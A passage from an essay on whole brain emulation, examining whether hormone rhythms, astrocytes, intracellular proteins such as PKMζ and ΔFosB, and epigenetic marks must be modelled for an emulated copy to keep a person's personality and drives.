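Eli Dourado, a former student of Robin Hanson, thinks the problem is far worse than this. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, he argues that humans evolved to live as Stone Age foragers and are poorly suited to modern life, citing high rates of depression in rich countries. He expects mental illness to be an emulation's main health problem, since it would have no heart disease or cancer. The emulation's makers could imitate some of what a forager's brain received, such as signals from sunlight, exercise and suitable food. But moving from an office to a disembodied existence is a much bigger change than moving from the savannah to an office, and for every factor the makers controlled there might be thousands they had never considered. He concludes that emulations would almost certainly go insane, and he doubts that later attempts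 would do much better.

People with high spinal cord injuries are a partial test of how much personality depends on the body. A complete injury in the neck cuts off feeling and voluntary movement in most of the body. Many patients become depressed, but they don't generally go mad, and their families still recognise them as the same people. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on this when they discuss an emulation with a generic spinal cord in place of its own. They expect it to be essentially paralysed for months while it adapts, and regard this as a practical limitation more than a threat to identity.

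However, these patients still have their glands, and their vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord, usually still works. Their cases show that a mind can survive without feeling or moving most of its body, but not that it can survive without the body's chemistry.

In Addison's disease, the adrenal glands stop making cortisol, and patients take replacement tablets for life. Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues (2023) note in *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* that many patients still report exhaustion, poor concentration and low mood on doses that doctors consider adequate. A rough artificial supply of a missing hormone therefore seems to keep people sane and recognisably themselves, but not always well.

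This counts against Dourado's prediction of rapid madness and makes a less dramatic outcome more likely, such as a tired or flat version of the person. He also treats environmental factors as though each needed separate attention. They all reach the brain through nerves and blood, so a modeller who reproduced those inputs would not need to know what sunlight does to the skin. An emulation with a simulated body and house would also not be disembodied in his sense.

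He is still right that nobody has tried removing everything at once. Endocrine patients typically lose one or a few glands, and the rest of the body can adjust. An emulation would start with every signal supplied artificially, and perhaps many of them slightly wrong. Years in unnatural surroundings might then bring slower changes.

### Steady levels and natural rhythms

The body rarely keeps a hormone at a constant level, though that is the easiest way to supply one. Cortisol is high in the morning, low at midnight, and released in pulses. *Subcutaneous pulsatile glucocorticoid replacement therapy* gives the average interval between pulses as 80 to 110 minutes, and reports that each one sets off a pulse of activity in the cells that respond to the hormone.

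Hormones sometimes have to arrive in pulses to have their effect. *Glucocorticoid-Mediated Developmental Programming of Vertebrate Stress Responsivity* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed rats' own supply of ACTH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands, and then infused it. Pulsed infusions made the adrenals release their stress hormone, but a constant infusion did not. A simulated adrenal gland that responded only to the average amount of ACTH would behave quite differently from a real one.

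Russell and colleagues tested whether pulses of cortisol affect how people feel. They randomly assigned 22 patients with adrenal failure to receive hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, either from a pump that imitated the natural rhythm or in ordinary tablets three times a day. Each patient spent six weeks on one treatment and later switched to the other. The total daily dose was the same for both, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew which treatment was which.

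The main outcome, accuracy at recognising emotions in faces, did not change. For positive expressions the difference was 0.84 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.69 to 5.38. But patients on the pump reported less fatigue and better mood, and were about 3 points more accurate at classifying negative descriptions of personality. With about 20 patients and many secondary measures, some of these gains may be due to chance.

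*Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* found something similar in healthy volunteers. The researchers blocked the volunteers' own cortisol and replaced it in three different patterns, and the pattern affected their well-being, the daily swings in their mood and their resting brain activity. By contrast, *The Functional and Clinical Significance of the 24-Hour Rhythm of Circulating Glucocorticoids* describes seven patients who felt no less healthy than before when they received a continuous infusion that followed the daily cortisol curve, at a considerably lower dose.

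I expect a constant cortisol level to make an emulation somewhat more tired or low in mood without making it a different person. Constant sex hormone levels could matter more to some people, since they might remove a monthly change in mood. In a mouse, they could remove or prolong a drive that normally comes and goes.

### Who chooses the settings

A modeller can't avoid choosing hormone settings, because leaving a hormone out is also a choice. The options need different data.

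| Setting | Data needed | Likely effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Levels at death | One blood sample | Keeps the chemistry of a dying or gravely ill person |
| Constant average | A few samples, or population figures | Loses daily and monthly changes |
| A typical person's rhythm | Population studies | Keeps the rhythm but loses individual differences |
| The person's own rhythm | Repeated samples while healthy | Closest to the original, if the neurons respond as hers did |

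The last option is easier than most of what emulation requires. Russell and colleagues used an automated sampler to take patients' blood every ten minutes for 24 hours, and existing laboratory methods can measure many hormones in blood. But the person has to be alive and reasonably well when the samples are taken. People who sign up for brain preservation could have this done now and repeat it every few years. Women who still have periods would also need samples taken throughout the menstrual cycle.

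The person about to be scanned is the obvious one to choose the copy's hormone levels. A woman with PMDD might ask for steady hormones, which would change her copy's drives in a way that she had wanted for years and that fits her values. An employer running the copy might prefer someone who was never tired and rarely upset, and could get closer to that by adjusting cortisol without altering the copy's memories. The copy might not realise that anything had changed.

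## Glial cells

Some chemicals that change a person's mood or drive act partly on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The most relevant glia here are astrocytes, bushy cells whose fine branches surround synapses. Experiments on fish and mice show that altering astrocytes can change how long an animal keeps trying or how readily it stops, though neuroscientists long regarded these cells mainly as support for neurons.

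An emulation may not need to model individual astrocytes. If their effect on neurons is slow and roughly uniform across a patch of tissue, a few numbers per patch might reproduce it.

### What astrocytes do at synapses

Astrocytes take up glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, within milliseconds of its release. According to *ASTROGLIA*, a 2025 review, they convert it into glutamine and return it to the neuron for reuse. They also help regulate potassium, which neurons release when they fire. If it built up outside the cells, nearby neurons would fire too easily.

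A modeller can probably include the housekeeping functions of astrocytes without modelling the cells themselves, for example by treating the speed of glutamate clearance as a property of the synapse.

Astrocytes also respond to neuromodulators, though they don't fire spikes. Noradrenaline raises the calcium level inside them, often throughout the cell, and the calcium can trigger the release of substances that act on neurons, such as ATP. Astrocytes also supply lactate, which *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes as supporting neurons while they form memories.

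For years researchers disputed whether calcium signals in astrocytes affected neurons much. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, describes experiments in mice in which artificially raising astrocyte calcium, or deleting a receptor that helps to produce the signals, made no notable difference to excitatory transmission in slices of hippocampus. The review suggests that the way the cells were stimulated may explain this. A later review, *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*, says that convincing evidence would require observing the calcium in awake, behaving animals, removing part of the signalling pathway from astrocytes alone, and then looking for a change in the circuit or the behaviour.

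### Giving up

Zebrafish larvae come close to meeting that standard. They are transparent, so a microscope can follow cells across the brain while the fish behaves. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to make swimming useless. A larva normally swims along with a moving pattern to hold its position. If its swimming doesn't affect the pattern, it struggles harder for a while and then stops swimming for tens of seconds.

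Neurons in the hindbrain that release noradrenaline respond to the failed attempts. Calcium then builds up in radial astroglia, the fish's counterpart of astrocytes, and the fish gives up. Blocking the calcium rise keeps the fish from giving up, and triggering it artificially makes the fish passive. Janelia, the institute where the team worked, reported that normal fish rarely paused, while fish with overactive astrocytes were passive more than half the time.

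This left open how a glial cell could stop a fish from swimming. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) traced the missing steps in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (norepinephrine is another name for noradrenaline). They engineered fish whose astroglia glowed red when calcium rose inside them and green when there was ATP outside them. During useless swimming, the calcium rose first and the ATP followed. Enzymes outside the cells turn ATP into adenosine, which excites a group of neurons that suppress swimming.

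The team interfered with several of these steps. Blocking α1 noradrenaline receptors with a drug made fish less passive but did not affect their initial struggle, while blocking β receptors weakened the struggle. Fish also gave up less when the team inhibited an enzyme that produces adenosine or blocked adenosine receptors with caffeine. Because drugs can affect other cells, the team also engineered astroglia to pump out calcium, and fish with these astroglia stayed passive for less time.

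Noradrenaline first makes the fish try harder and then, through glia, makes it stop. But the animals were larvae held still in gel with only their tails free, and many imaging comparisons used four to seven fish per group. Giving up for half a minute is also very different from human discouragement.

### Noradrenaline in the mouse brain

The evidence in mice concerns synapses rather than behaviour. Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied slices of mouse hippocampus in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, the preprint of a companion to Chen's paper. Noradrenaline weakens excitatory synapses in the hippocampus by making the sending neuron less likely to release its transmitter. Researchers had generally assumed that it does this by acting on receptors on the neurons.

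To test this, Lefton and colleagues deleted the relevant α1 receptor from neurons in some mice and from astrocytes in others. Noradrenaline still weakened synapses in the mice without the neuronal receptors, but not in those without the astrocyte receptors. Destroying adenosine in the fluid around the cells also stopped the weakening, so the chemical route resembles the one in fish, though it uses a different adenosine receptor.

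This could cause trouble for the plan of measuring receptors on each type of neuron, because a laboratory that measured α1 receptors only on a woman's neurons would miss the ones responsible for this effect. But a modeller need not add astrocytes to correct the mistake. When the team stimulated noradrenaline fibres with one flash of light per second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off. A rule that lowered transmitter release on that timescale would have much the same effect, provided its strength was based on the right receptors.

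The finding covers only one kind of synapse, studied in slices, which have no behaviour to observe. Noradrenaline also acts directly on neurons through other receptors, and the β-blocker result in fish illustrates that one chemical can have several effects by different routes.

### Repeating an action

Perseveration, which means continuing an action when there is no longer a reason to, is a feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder and Huntington's disease. In *Crym-positive striatal astrocytes gate perseverative behaviour*, Ollivier, Soto and colleagues (2024) found that astrocytes in part of the striatum help prevent it in mice.

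About half of the astrocytes in the mouse striatum, and about 90% of those in its central part, contain a protein called μ-crystallin. When gene editing reduced this protein by about 80% in the central astrocytes of adult mice, the mice buried more marbles, groomed themselves for longer and spent more time licking a water spout. They moved normally and were no more anxious than other mice. They also licked as much as other mice after going without water, and groomed as much when sprayed with water. Their thirst therefore seems to have been normal, and the fault was that they continued these behaviours without a need.

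These astrocytes normally add GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, to the fluid between cells. The GABA inhibits fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In slices from ordinary mice, a drug that blocked this inhibition raised the rate of small excitatory signals by 62%. In slices from the edited mice, the drug made almost no difference because there was little inhibition left to block.

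Ollivier and colleagues then gave the edited mice an artificial receptor in the neurons that send fibres to the central striatum, so that a drug could quieten them. The drug brought grooming and marble-burying back towards normal, although the astrocytes still lacked the protein. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the amount of restraint, whichever cells supply it.

A structural scan would probably have missed the fault. The edited astrocytes had essentially normal shapes, and the striatal neurons had normal branches and a normal number and size of spines. An emulation built from such a scan might therefore lose a person's tendency to repeat things, just as it might lose the lifelong worrier's anxiety.

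Another line of mice, which lacks the protein SAPAP3, grooms compulsively and is anxious. *Astrocyte Dysfunctions in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a 2025 review, reports that activating a signalling pathway in the animals' striatal astrocytes reduced both the grooming and the anxiety. Both neurons and astrocytes make SAPAP3, as *On astrocyte-neuron interactions* notes, so the experiment shows that changing astrocytes can relieve the behaviour but not which cells cause it.

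### Memory recall

None of these experiments requires neighbouring astrocytes to hold different information. Research on memory is harder to reconcile with averaging across astrocytes. In 2024, Williamson and colleagues reported in *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall* that learning switches on a gene in a subset of astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus. Reactivating those astrocytes later prompted the mice to recall the memory, and deleting a different gene from them impaired recall.

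If a memory depends on which astrocytes learning has marked, a model that averages astrocytes across the hippocampus would lose part of that memory. But the marked astrocytes lie close to neurons involved in the same memory, so a model might reproduce their effect by adding a variable to those neurons' synapses, without representing the astrocytes as cells. The experiments reactivated the astrocytes artificially, which shows that they can prompt recall but not how much information they hold that the neurons lack.

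### Individual cells or averages

Giving up can be modelled with one slow number. Let A stand for the astroglial signal in a region. At each failed attempt, a fraction d of the old signal remains and the failure adds an amount s:

A(n+1) = d × A(n) + s.

Suppose the fish gives up when A reaches 5. If d is 0.9 and s is 1, it gives up at the seventh failure. If s is 1.1, it gives up at the sixth. If d is 0.8 and s is 1, A approaches 5 but never reaches it, so the fish never gives up. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model that leaves out individual glial cells can get persistence badly wrong if d or s is slightly off. If anything similar happens in people, a copy of a stubborn man would need values of d and s close to his.

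The evidence from fish fits a regional variable fairly well. Chen and colleagues describe the astroglial response to noradrenaline as "widespread and quite synchronized". *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, a 2026 zebrafish study, found that destroying the same group of noradrenaline neurons largely removed the brain-wide increase in astroglial activity that low oxygen causes. Much of what these cells do therefore seems to follow a shared signal that the model would need anyway.

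A single variable for the whole brain would be too crude, however. In the central striatum, astrocytes add GABA to the surrounding fluid, while in the dorsolateral striatum they remove it. Chen and colleagues also point out that regions could differ in how much ATP their astroglia release, how fast enzymes convert it and how many adenosine receptors the neurons have. A modeller could handle this by giving each region its own settings.

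Astrocytes also have small calcium signals confined to parts of the cell, which might affect some synapses and not others. If these signals matter, the model would need a slow variable for each synapse or small group of synapses.

Averaging astrocyte activity fails when its pattern across cells matters as well as the total. Suppose four astrocytes each strengthen nearby synapses in proportion to their own activity a, and those synapses have weights w. The astrocytes' combined effect is the sum of w × a over the four cells.

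| Weights of nearby synapses | Activity of the four astrocytes | True effect | Effect using the average activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 12 | 8 |

The average works in the upper row because the active astrocytes are not especially near the strong synapses. In the lower row, the active astrocytes are nearer the strong synapses, as they might be if learning had marked them, so the average misses a third of the effect.

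Researchers could test this in animals by activating the same number of astrocytes to the same degree in two different patterns. If the patterns reliably produced different behaviour, a regional average would be inadequate. To show that a model needs the astrocytes themselves, they would also have to show that slow variables attached to the synapses could not reproduce the difference. Those variables might fail if each astrocyte combined signals from thousands of unrelated synapses and stored information that could not be inferred from the neurons. No experiment described here has shown this.

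### What glia would add to the cost

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that if glial processing is important and fine-grained, so that a model must treat glia in the same way as neurons, storage would rise by at least a factor of ten. At level 4, that would raise their figure from 8,000 terabytes to at least 80,000.

Glia would add much less to an emulation's processing than to its memory, because glial calcium changes over seconds while spikes last about a millisecond. If glia added nine variables for every neuronal one, but the computer updated them a thousand times less often, processing would increase by about 1%. This assumes that the model's synapses already include fast glial work, such as clearing glutamate.

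Slow variables would need much less storage. One extra byte for each of the 10¹⁵ connections in the roadmap's level 4 estimate would add 1,000 terabytes, an eighth of the original storage. A few numbers for each of a million patches of tissue would fit on a phone. Measuring these variables is harder than storing them, as it is for neuromodulators.

Almost no current brain models include glia, and data on glia are even scarcer than data on neurons, according to a reply, apparently from Schons, to a reader's question about his 2026 Asimov Press essay. He wouldn't be surprised if future models included glial data to account for how these cells modulate neurons. Such models could represent glia as either averaged variables or individual cells.

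### Differences between people

There is very little evidence that glia account for stable differences between people. In the fish and mouse experiments, researchers disabled or overdrove a mechanism that the animals share. The results don't show that naturally persistent fish have different astroglia from fish that give up easily, or that ordinary variation in μ-crystallin makes one mouse more repetitive than another.

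The human evidence comes mainly from the brains of people who died with a disorder. Using existing data, Ollivier and colleagues found that the gene for μ-crystallin was active at about 40% of its usual level in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, in people with OCD and in people with Huntington's disease. The low level could have contributed to their symptoms, or resulted from years of illness or medication. It is particularly hard to interpret in Huntington's disease, which kills many cells in this region.

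*GABAergic Network Dysregulation in Alcohol Use Disorder*, a 2026 review, suggests that the protein astrocytes use to transport GABA may affect whether behaviour stays flexible or becomes habitual. If so, differences between people's astrocytes could matter to a drinker trying to stop. This is still a hypothesis about a disorder, and it explains even less about why some healthy people are more stubborn than others.

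## Gene expression and molecules inside the neuron

Oestrogen changes a mouse's sexual behaviour partly by making brain cells produce new proteins, and learning switches on a gene in some astrocytes. Neurons also constantly adjust their gene activity and proteins. The builders of an emulation might need to model these molecules for either of two reasons.

The molecules inside a neuron might hold information about a person that the size and position of her synapses don't reveal. If so, a scan has to record them or the copy will lack that information. Or they might only help change the brain over hours and days. The emulation would then need rules for how they do this, but researchers could work those out by studying other brains.

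### How a memory outlives its proteins

Most of the proteins at a synapse last between hours and weeks. If a protein has a half-life of two days, about one in 33,000 of today's molecules will be left after a month. In 1984 Francis Crick suggested that a memory might survive this turnover if the molecules at a synapse held one another in place, so that the cell could replace them one at a time without altering the whole.

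Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, proposed that two proteins could together make memories last. PKMζ is an enzyme that keeps a synapse strong by maintaining extra AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast response to glutamate. It lacks the part that switches related enzymes off, so its activity depends on how much of it there is. KIBRA, a scaffolding protein, seems to anchor PKMζ at particular synapses.

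The team strongly stimulated some synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus, waited three hours, and then applied ζ-stat, a drug that blocks the site where PKMζ binds KIBRA. Over the next four hours, the strengthened responses fell by about 2.5 standard deviations, while unstimulated synapses in the same slices did not measurably change. In a further experiment, washing out the drug did not restore the strengthened responses.

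They also trained mice on a slowly rotating platform with a shock zone that stayed still relative to the room. The platform kept carrying the mice towards the zone, so they had to use landmarks on the walls to avoid it. A day later, 11 mice received ζ-stat in the hippocampus and 11 received an inactive fluid. Two days after that, with the shocks off, the mice given ζ-stat no longer avoided the zone. They could still learn to avoid a new one.

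A second blocker, K-ZAP, is a short copy of the part of KIBRA that binds PKMζ. It disrupted the memory even when the team injected it four weeks after training (9 mice, against 7 controls). The drug's effect on how performance changed between sessions accounted for 38% of the variation left after setting aside the experiment's other effects, compared with 11% for ζ-stat in the earlier experiment.

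### Doubts about the pair

PKMζ's role in memory had already been challenged in 2013, when two groups independently reported that mice engineered to lack it could still form memories. Tsokas et al. (2026) argue that a related enzyme, PKCι, takes over when PKMζ is missing. When they deleted the PKMζ gene, PKCι rose to about four times its usual level in part of the hippocampus. When they deleted both genes, mice could learn to avoid a shock zone within a session but did not remember it the next day. These experiments used eight mice per group, and much of the team had worked on the earlier studies.

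Another problem is that much of the early evidence for PKMζ came from ZIP, a peptide that also erased memories in mice without PKMζ. *Cationic peptides cause memory loss through endophilin-mediated endocytosis* proposes that positively charged peptides such as ZIP make neurons pull newly added AMPA receptors back inside the cell, independently of PKMζ. According to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Discovery of a New Synaptic Mechanism Through Which Memories Are Maintained*, mice could relearn afterwards, so the peptides had not simply damaged the tissue.

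K-ZAP is also positively charged, so its effect on memory might likewise come from its charge. But neither K-ZAP nor ζ-stat affected memory in mice without PKMζ, which is hard to explain if charge alone causes the effect. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, also found that K-ZAP had no effect when they replaced one of its positively charged amino acids with a neutral one. This control used only five mice per group, and four of the untreated mice came from earlier experiments.

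Outside opinion is mixed. Karl Peter Giese, a neurobiologist at King's College London, told Quanta Magazine in *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) that the case for the pair was "very convincing". David Glanzman of the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted that KIBRA keeps PKMζ active at synapses but doubted that memories are stored there. He once thought that blocking a similar molecule erased memories in sea slugs, but later found that he could restore them. He now favours the view that molecules inside the neuron store memories and that synaptic strengthening follows.

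The pair can't be the only way to keep a memory. In normal mice, ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not disrupt the memory of a place where the mice had been shocked, although in the amygdala it did disrupt the memory of a tone that had come before a shock.

### Clusters and what a copy would need of them

Even a bound pair of KIBRA and PKMζ molecules eventually falls apart, and free PKMζ breaks down quickly. Hsieh and colleagues therefore propose that several pairs join into a cluster, in which the remaining molecules hold the place of any that are lost. Suppose, for illustration, that each place is empty 10% of the time, independently of the others. Both places in a pair would be empty 1% of the time, but all six places in a cluster of three pairs would be empty only one millionth of the time. Evidence for the clusters comes from a mathematical model, structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, and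 a test in which ζ-stat disrupted a four-week-old memory in five mice. Rudy (2026), in *Oligomer logic of memory molecules*, says the work achieves Crick's solution, but he is a co-author of the PKCι study. Nobody has yet seen the clusters replace their members in a living brain.

An emulation may not need the molecular machinery that maintains synapses in order to keep a memory. A cell has to keep replacing worn-out molecules to hold a synapse at strength 3, whereas a computer can store the number 3 indefinitely. If the proteins KIBRA and PKMζ only keep strong synapses strong, a scan that measured synaptic strength accurately would already contain the information they protect.

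The scan would estimate a synapse's strength from its size, and the estimate might be poor. If size and strength had a correlation of 0.9, size would leave 19% of the variation in strength unexplained (1 − 0.9²). Measuring AMPA receptors or PKMζ might explain some of the remaining variation. The emulation would also need a substitute for the machinery's role in forgetting, because if it never weakened a synapse, it would gradually become unlike any human.

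### Editing a gene in a memory

According to *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research*, Crick also speculated that memory might be stored in changes to stretches of DNA. A cell can make a gene easier or harder to use without changing the gene's sequence, by adding or removing chemical marks on the DNA or on the proteins the DNA winds around. Some of these epigenetic changes last a long time, and an ordinary structural scan would not show them.

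Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, tested whether the epigenetic state of a single gene could affect a memory. The gene was Arc, which helps regulate changes at synapses. They engineered male mice so that only neurons active during learning in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, produced a tool that made Arc harder or easier for the cell to use. The mice learned to expect a shock in a particular box, and the researchers measured how long they froze when they returned to it.

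| Experiment | Edited mice | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repress Arc after learning | 9 | 9 | Less freezing |
| Activate Arc after weak training | 11 | 9 | More freezing |
| Activate Arc, then block the tool | 8 | 7 (tool left working) | The improvement disappeared |
| Activate Arc from four days after training | 10 | 9 | More freezing |
| Repress Arc from four days after training | 12 | 16 | Less freezing |

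Activating Arc did not make mice freeze if they had visited the box without receiving a shock, so the edit strengthened an existing fear but did not create one. The last two experiments matter most for emulation, because a memory has normally become stable by the fourth day. But they are somewhat weaker evidence, since at least one comparison was borderline (p ≤ 0.065). Several analyses used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Coda and colleagues note that they studied one site on one gene, in one brain region and one task.

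The experiment shows that epigenetic marks can control how strongly a mouse expresses a memory, but not that the marks hold the memory's content. The tool changed Arc expression in the same direction in every cell it reached. If three neurons contribute 5, 1 and 3 to a memory and the edit doubles each contribution to 10, 2 and 6, their relative contributions stay the same.

To establish that the marks hold content, researchers would have to show that natural differences in marks between memory cells carry information that the cells' connections don't. *New Insights on Retrieval-Induced and Ongoing Memory Consolidation*, a 2015 review, describes a middle position in which stable marks in the nucleus work with tags at particular synapses. A nucleus serves thousands of synapses, so its marks alone probably couldn't specify which ones to strengthen.

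A mechanism that only adjusts the strength of a response could still matter for personality. A woman who clearly remembers a humiliation at school but no longer flinches at it has changed, possibly for the better.

### From a spike to a changed neuron

The second reason to model molecules is to capture how neurons change after the emulation starts. A brief burst of activity can change a neuron for weeks through a series of steps, each slower than the last.

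| Step | What happens | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A neuron releases glutamate, which opens receptors on the next neuron | Milliseconds |
| Calcium | Calcium enters the receiving neuron | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Signalling | Calcium activates enzymes, which add AMPA receptors at the synapse and send signals to the nucleus | Seconds to minutes |
| Gene activation | The nucleus makes working copies of genes such as Fos and Arc | Minutes to hours |
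| New protein | The cell builds proteins from these copies | Under an hour to many hours |
| Lasting change | New receptors and scaffolding stabilise the synapse, or new ion channels alter the neuron's excitability | Hours to weeks or longer |

Neurons can make some proteins without first copying the gene. They store RNA copies of the gene for PKMζ in their dendrites and block their use until strong activity lifts the block. Other changes take longer than the table suggests. *Epigenetic Changes and Chromatin Reorganization in Brain Function* reports that gene activity and DNA folding in the memory cells of mice differed between 90 minutes after learning, five days after learning, and recall.

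Because the nucleus serves the whole neuron, activity at one synapse can affect how another changes. Weak stimulation normally strengthens a synapse only temporarily, but in the 1990s, researchers working on hippocampal slices found that the strengthening lasted if other synapses on the same cells received strong stimulation at around the same time. The usual explanation is that weak stimulation leaves a temporary tag at the synapse, and strong stimulation makes the cell produce proteins that any tagged synapse can use.

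A simple rule can imitate this. Let T be a synapse's tag, which fades over an hour or two, and P the neuron's supply of new protein. The synapse's lasting strength grows by T × P. A weak experience that leaves a tag of 0.5 produces no lasting change if P is 0 and a change of 0.5 if P is 1. So a man might remember what he had for lunch on the day his daughter was born but forget every other lunch that month. An emulation without P would treat that lunch like all the others.

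It is unclear how much of the chain an emulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom were unsure whether it must simulate gene networks. They estimated that about 200 chemical species are involved in synaptic plasticity and noted that many may be redundant. Tracking 200 chemicals at each of 10¹⁵ synapses would take 2 × 10¹⁷ numbers, while P would take one number per neuron, or 86 billion in all.

PKCι can stand in for PKMζ, so a modeller may be able to represent the two enzymes with one variable. But Tsokas et al. cite a study in which mice without PKMζ lacked lasting synaptic strengthening in the medial prefrontal cortex, though such mice have it in the hippocampus. A single rule for the whole brain would therefore be wrong for one of the two regions.

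### A protein that changes what a mouse wants

Addictive drugs act through the same chain. Cocaine raises dopamine in the striatum, and neurons there switch on several genes, including Fos and its relative FosB. Most of the resulting proteins break down within hours. ΔFosB, a shortened form of the FosB protein, lacks parts that would mark it for rapid destruction, so it accumulates with repeated doses and lasts for weeks. ΔFosB regulates other genes, which changes how the neuron responds.

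Suppose each daily dose adds one unit of ΔFosB and the cell loses 10% of its store each day. After n doses the level is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

That gives 1 unit after the first dose, 5.2 after a week and 9.6 after a month. If dosing stops after 30 doses, 4.6 units remain a week later and 0.4 a month later. A related protein that lost 99% each day would never rise much above 1 unit. These rates are illustrative, but they show how a cell can keep a rough count of recent doses without storing it in its connections.

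Colby and colleagues reported in 2003 that mice engineered to produce extra ΔFosB in the striatal neurons that mostly carry D1 dopamine receptors were more motivated to get cocaine. These mice learned to give themselves cocaine at low doses more readily than other mice, and worked harder for each dose as the researchers raised the effort required. They learned to work for food only as quickly as other mice, so the protein had not simply made them better learners. Werme and colleagues reported in 2002 that extra ΔFosB in this class of neurons also made mice run more on a wheel, while extra ΔFosB mainly in the other major class made them run less.

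This is good evidence that a molecule inside the neuron can change how much an animal wants something. The engineered mice had ΔFosB without the weeks of drug-taking that normally produce it. But the engineering may have produced more of it, or for longer, than a drug would. ΔFosB also can't explain why people relapse after years of abstinence, because it would be gone by then. Longer-lasting changes in synapses or epigenetic marks presumably explain that, and ΔFosB may help cause some of them.

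Suppose a laboratory scans a man a week after his last dose of cocaine and records only the connections between his neurons. The copy might be less drawn to the drug than he was, because it would lack the ΔFosB that had accumulated in his brain. If the emulation also lacked the rule by which ΔFosB builds up, the copy could keep the cravings stored in its synapses but would not develop new ones in the normal way. Both faults might look like improvements, but the second could extend well beyond drugs, since the running-wheel result suggests that ΔFosB also affects ordinary rewards.

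### Differences between identical mice

A person's DNA is easy to sequence, but it may not be enough to recover the molecular details. In 2013, Julia Freund and colleagues reported putting 40 genetically identical female mice in one large, elaborate enclosure for about three months and tracking their movements with electronic tags. The mice grew more different in how widely they explored, and those whose roaming increased most tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus.

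The mice shared their genes and their enclosure, so something else made them diverge. Small early differences may have grown as each mouse's behaviour led it to different experiences. An emulation built from an average brain and a person's genome would therefore lose much of what makes that person an individual, even if researchers understood perfectly what each gene does.

The experiment provides much less evidence about where the differences are stored. New neurons and their connections are structural, so a good scan would capture them. However, the link between roaming and new neurons was a correlation, and wide roaming may have produced the neurons rather than the other way round. The mice could also have differed in their receptors, hormone levels or epigenetic marks, which the study did not compare. The study therefore provides only limited support for either side of the argument about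 molecular detail.

### Measuring molecules or inferring them

An electron microscope scan doesn't identify receptors or most other proteins in a cell, or show which genes the cell was using. This is the main objection of people who think a purely structural scan would lose part of the person. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 17 respondents (81%) said that traceable connections, measured in enough samples, could convince them that a preserved brain still held what mattered for identity and most long-term memories. Only 9 (43%) said the same of molecular measurements that record where each molecule is. One respondent wanted measurements of the location, number and type of receptors on neurons.

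The question was about what would prove good preservation, so these answers don't establish what a scan must record. Someone could accept intact connections as a sign that the molecules had also survived, and still want to measure the molecules before building a copy.

Measuring every molecule would be even harder than measuring every receptor. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so recording the activity of each one in 86 billion neurons would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Recording a typical value for each gene in each of 3,000 cell types would take only 60 million, and researchers could get these from other people's brains. Some molecular information can also be inferred from a neuron's structure. Software can often predict which transmitter a fly neuron releases from how its synapses look in electron microscope images, even though the images have no chemical labels.

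How well inference works depends on the kind of detail.

| Molecular detail | Best guess without measuring it | What the guess would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a synapse | Its size | Differences in strength between synapses of equal size |
| Usual channels and receptors | Average for the cell type | How this person differs from the average |
| Traces of recent events, such as ΔFosB | Usually none | The person's recent history |
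| Long-lasting epigenetic marks | Average for the cell type | Marks left by the person's own experience |
| Rules linking activity to genes | Experiments on other brains | Personal differences in how fast the rules act |

Inference is least reliable for the changes that experience leaves in particular cells, and it is still unclear how much personality and motivation depend on them. A laboratory could correct the averages with fewer measurements by extending the sampling plan for receptors to gene activity. Measuring 1,000 neurons of each type would take three million cells, or about 0.0035% of the brain's neurons. This would show whether a person's dopamine-sensitive neurons had unusually high ΔFosB as a group, but it would not find the few cells changed by a single frightening experience.

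## Random and systematic errors in a copied brain

A laboratory that fills gaps in its measurements with averages or inferences risks introducing errors into the copy. A human emulation would need roughly 10¹⁴ parameters, and some of them are bound to be wrong. Small errors in these parameters might produce a person only slightly different from the original, or they might combine to produce someone who wants quite different things.

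How much copying errors change personality and motivation depends a lot on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors are independent mistakes in many parameters, and they tend to cancel out. A systematic error doesn't cancel out, because it repeats the same mistake across a whole class of parameters. Nobody has copied a brain with errors of a known size, so the evidence comes from recordings in rodents, a small circuit in crabs and lobsters, and patients with brain damage.

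### Errors smaller than the brain's noise

Sandberg and Bostrom allow a less strict standard, under which an emulation's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise, meaning variation that carries no information. For example, a synapse sometimes fails to release its transmitter when a spike arrives, and some processes inside a neuron involve so few molecules that whether a gene switches on is a matter of chance.

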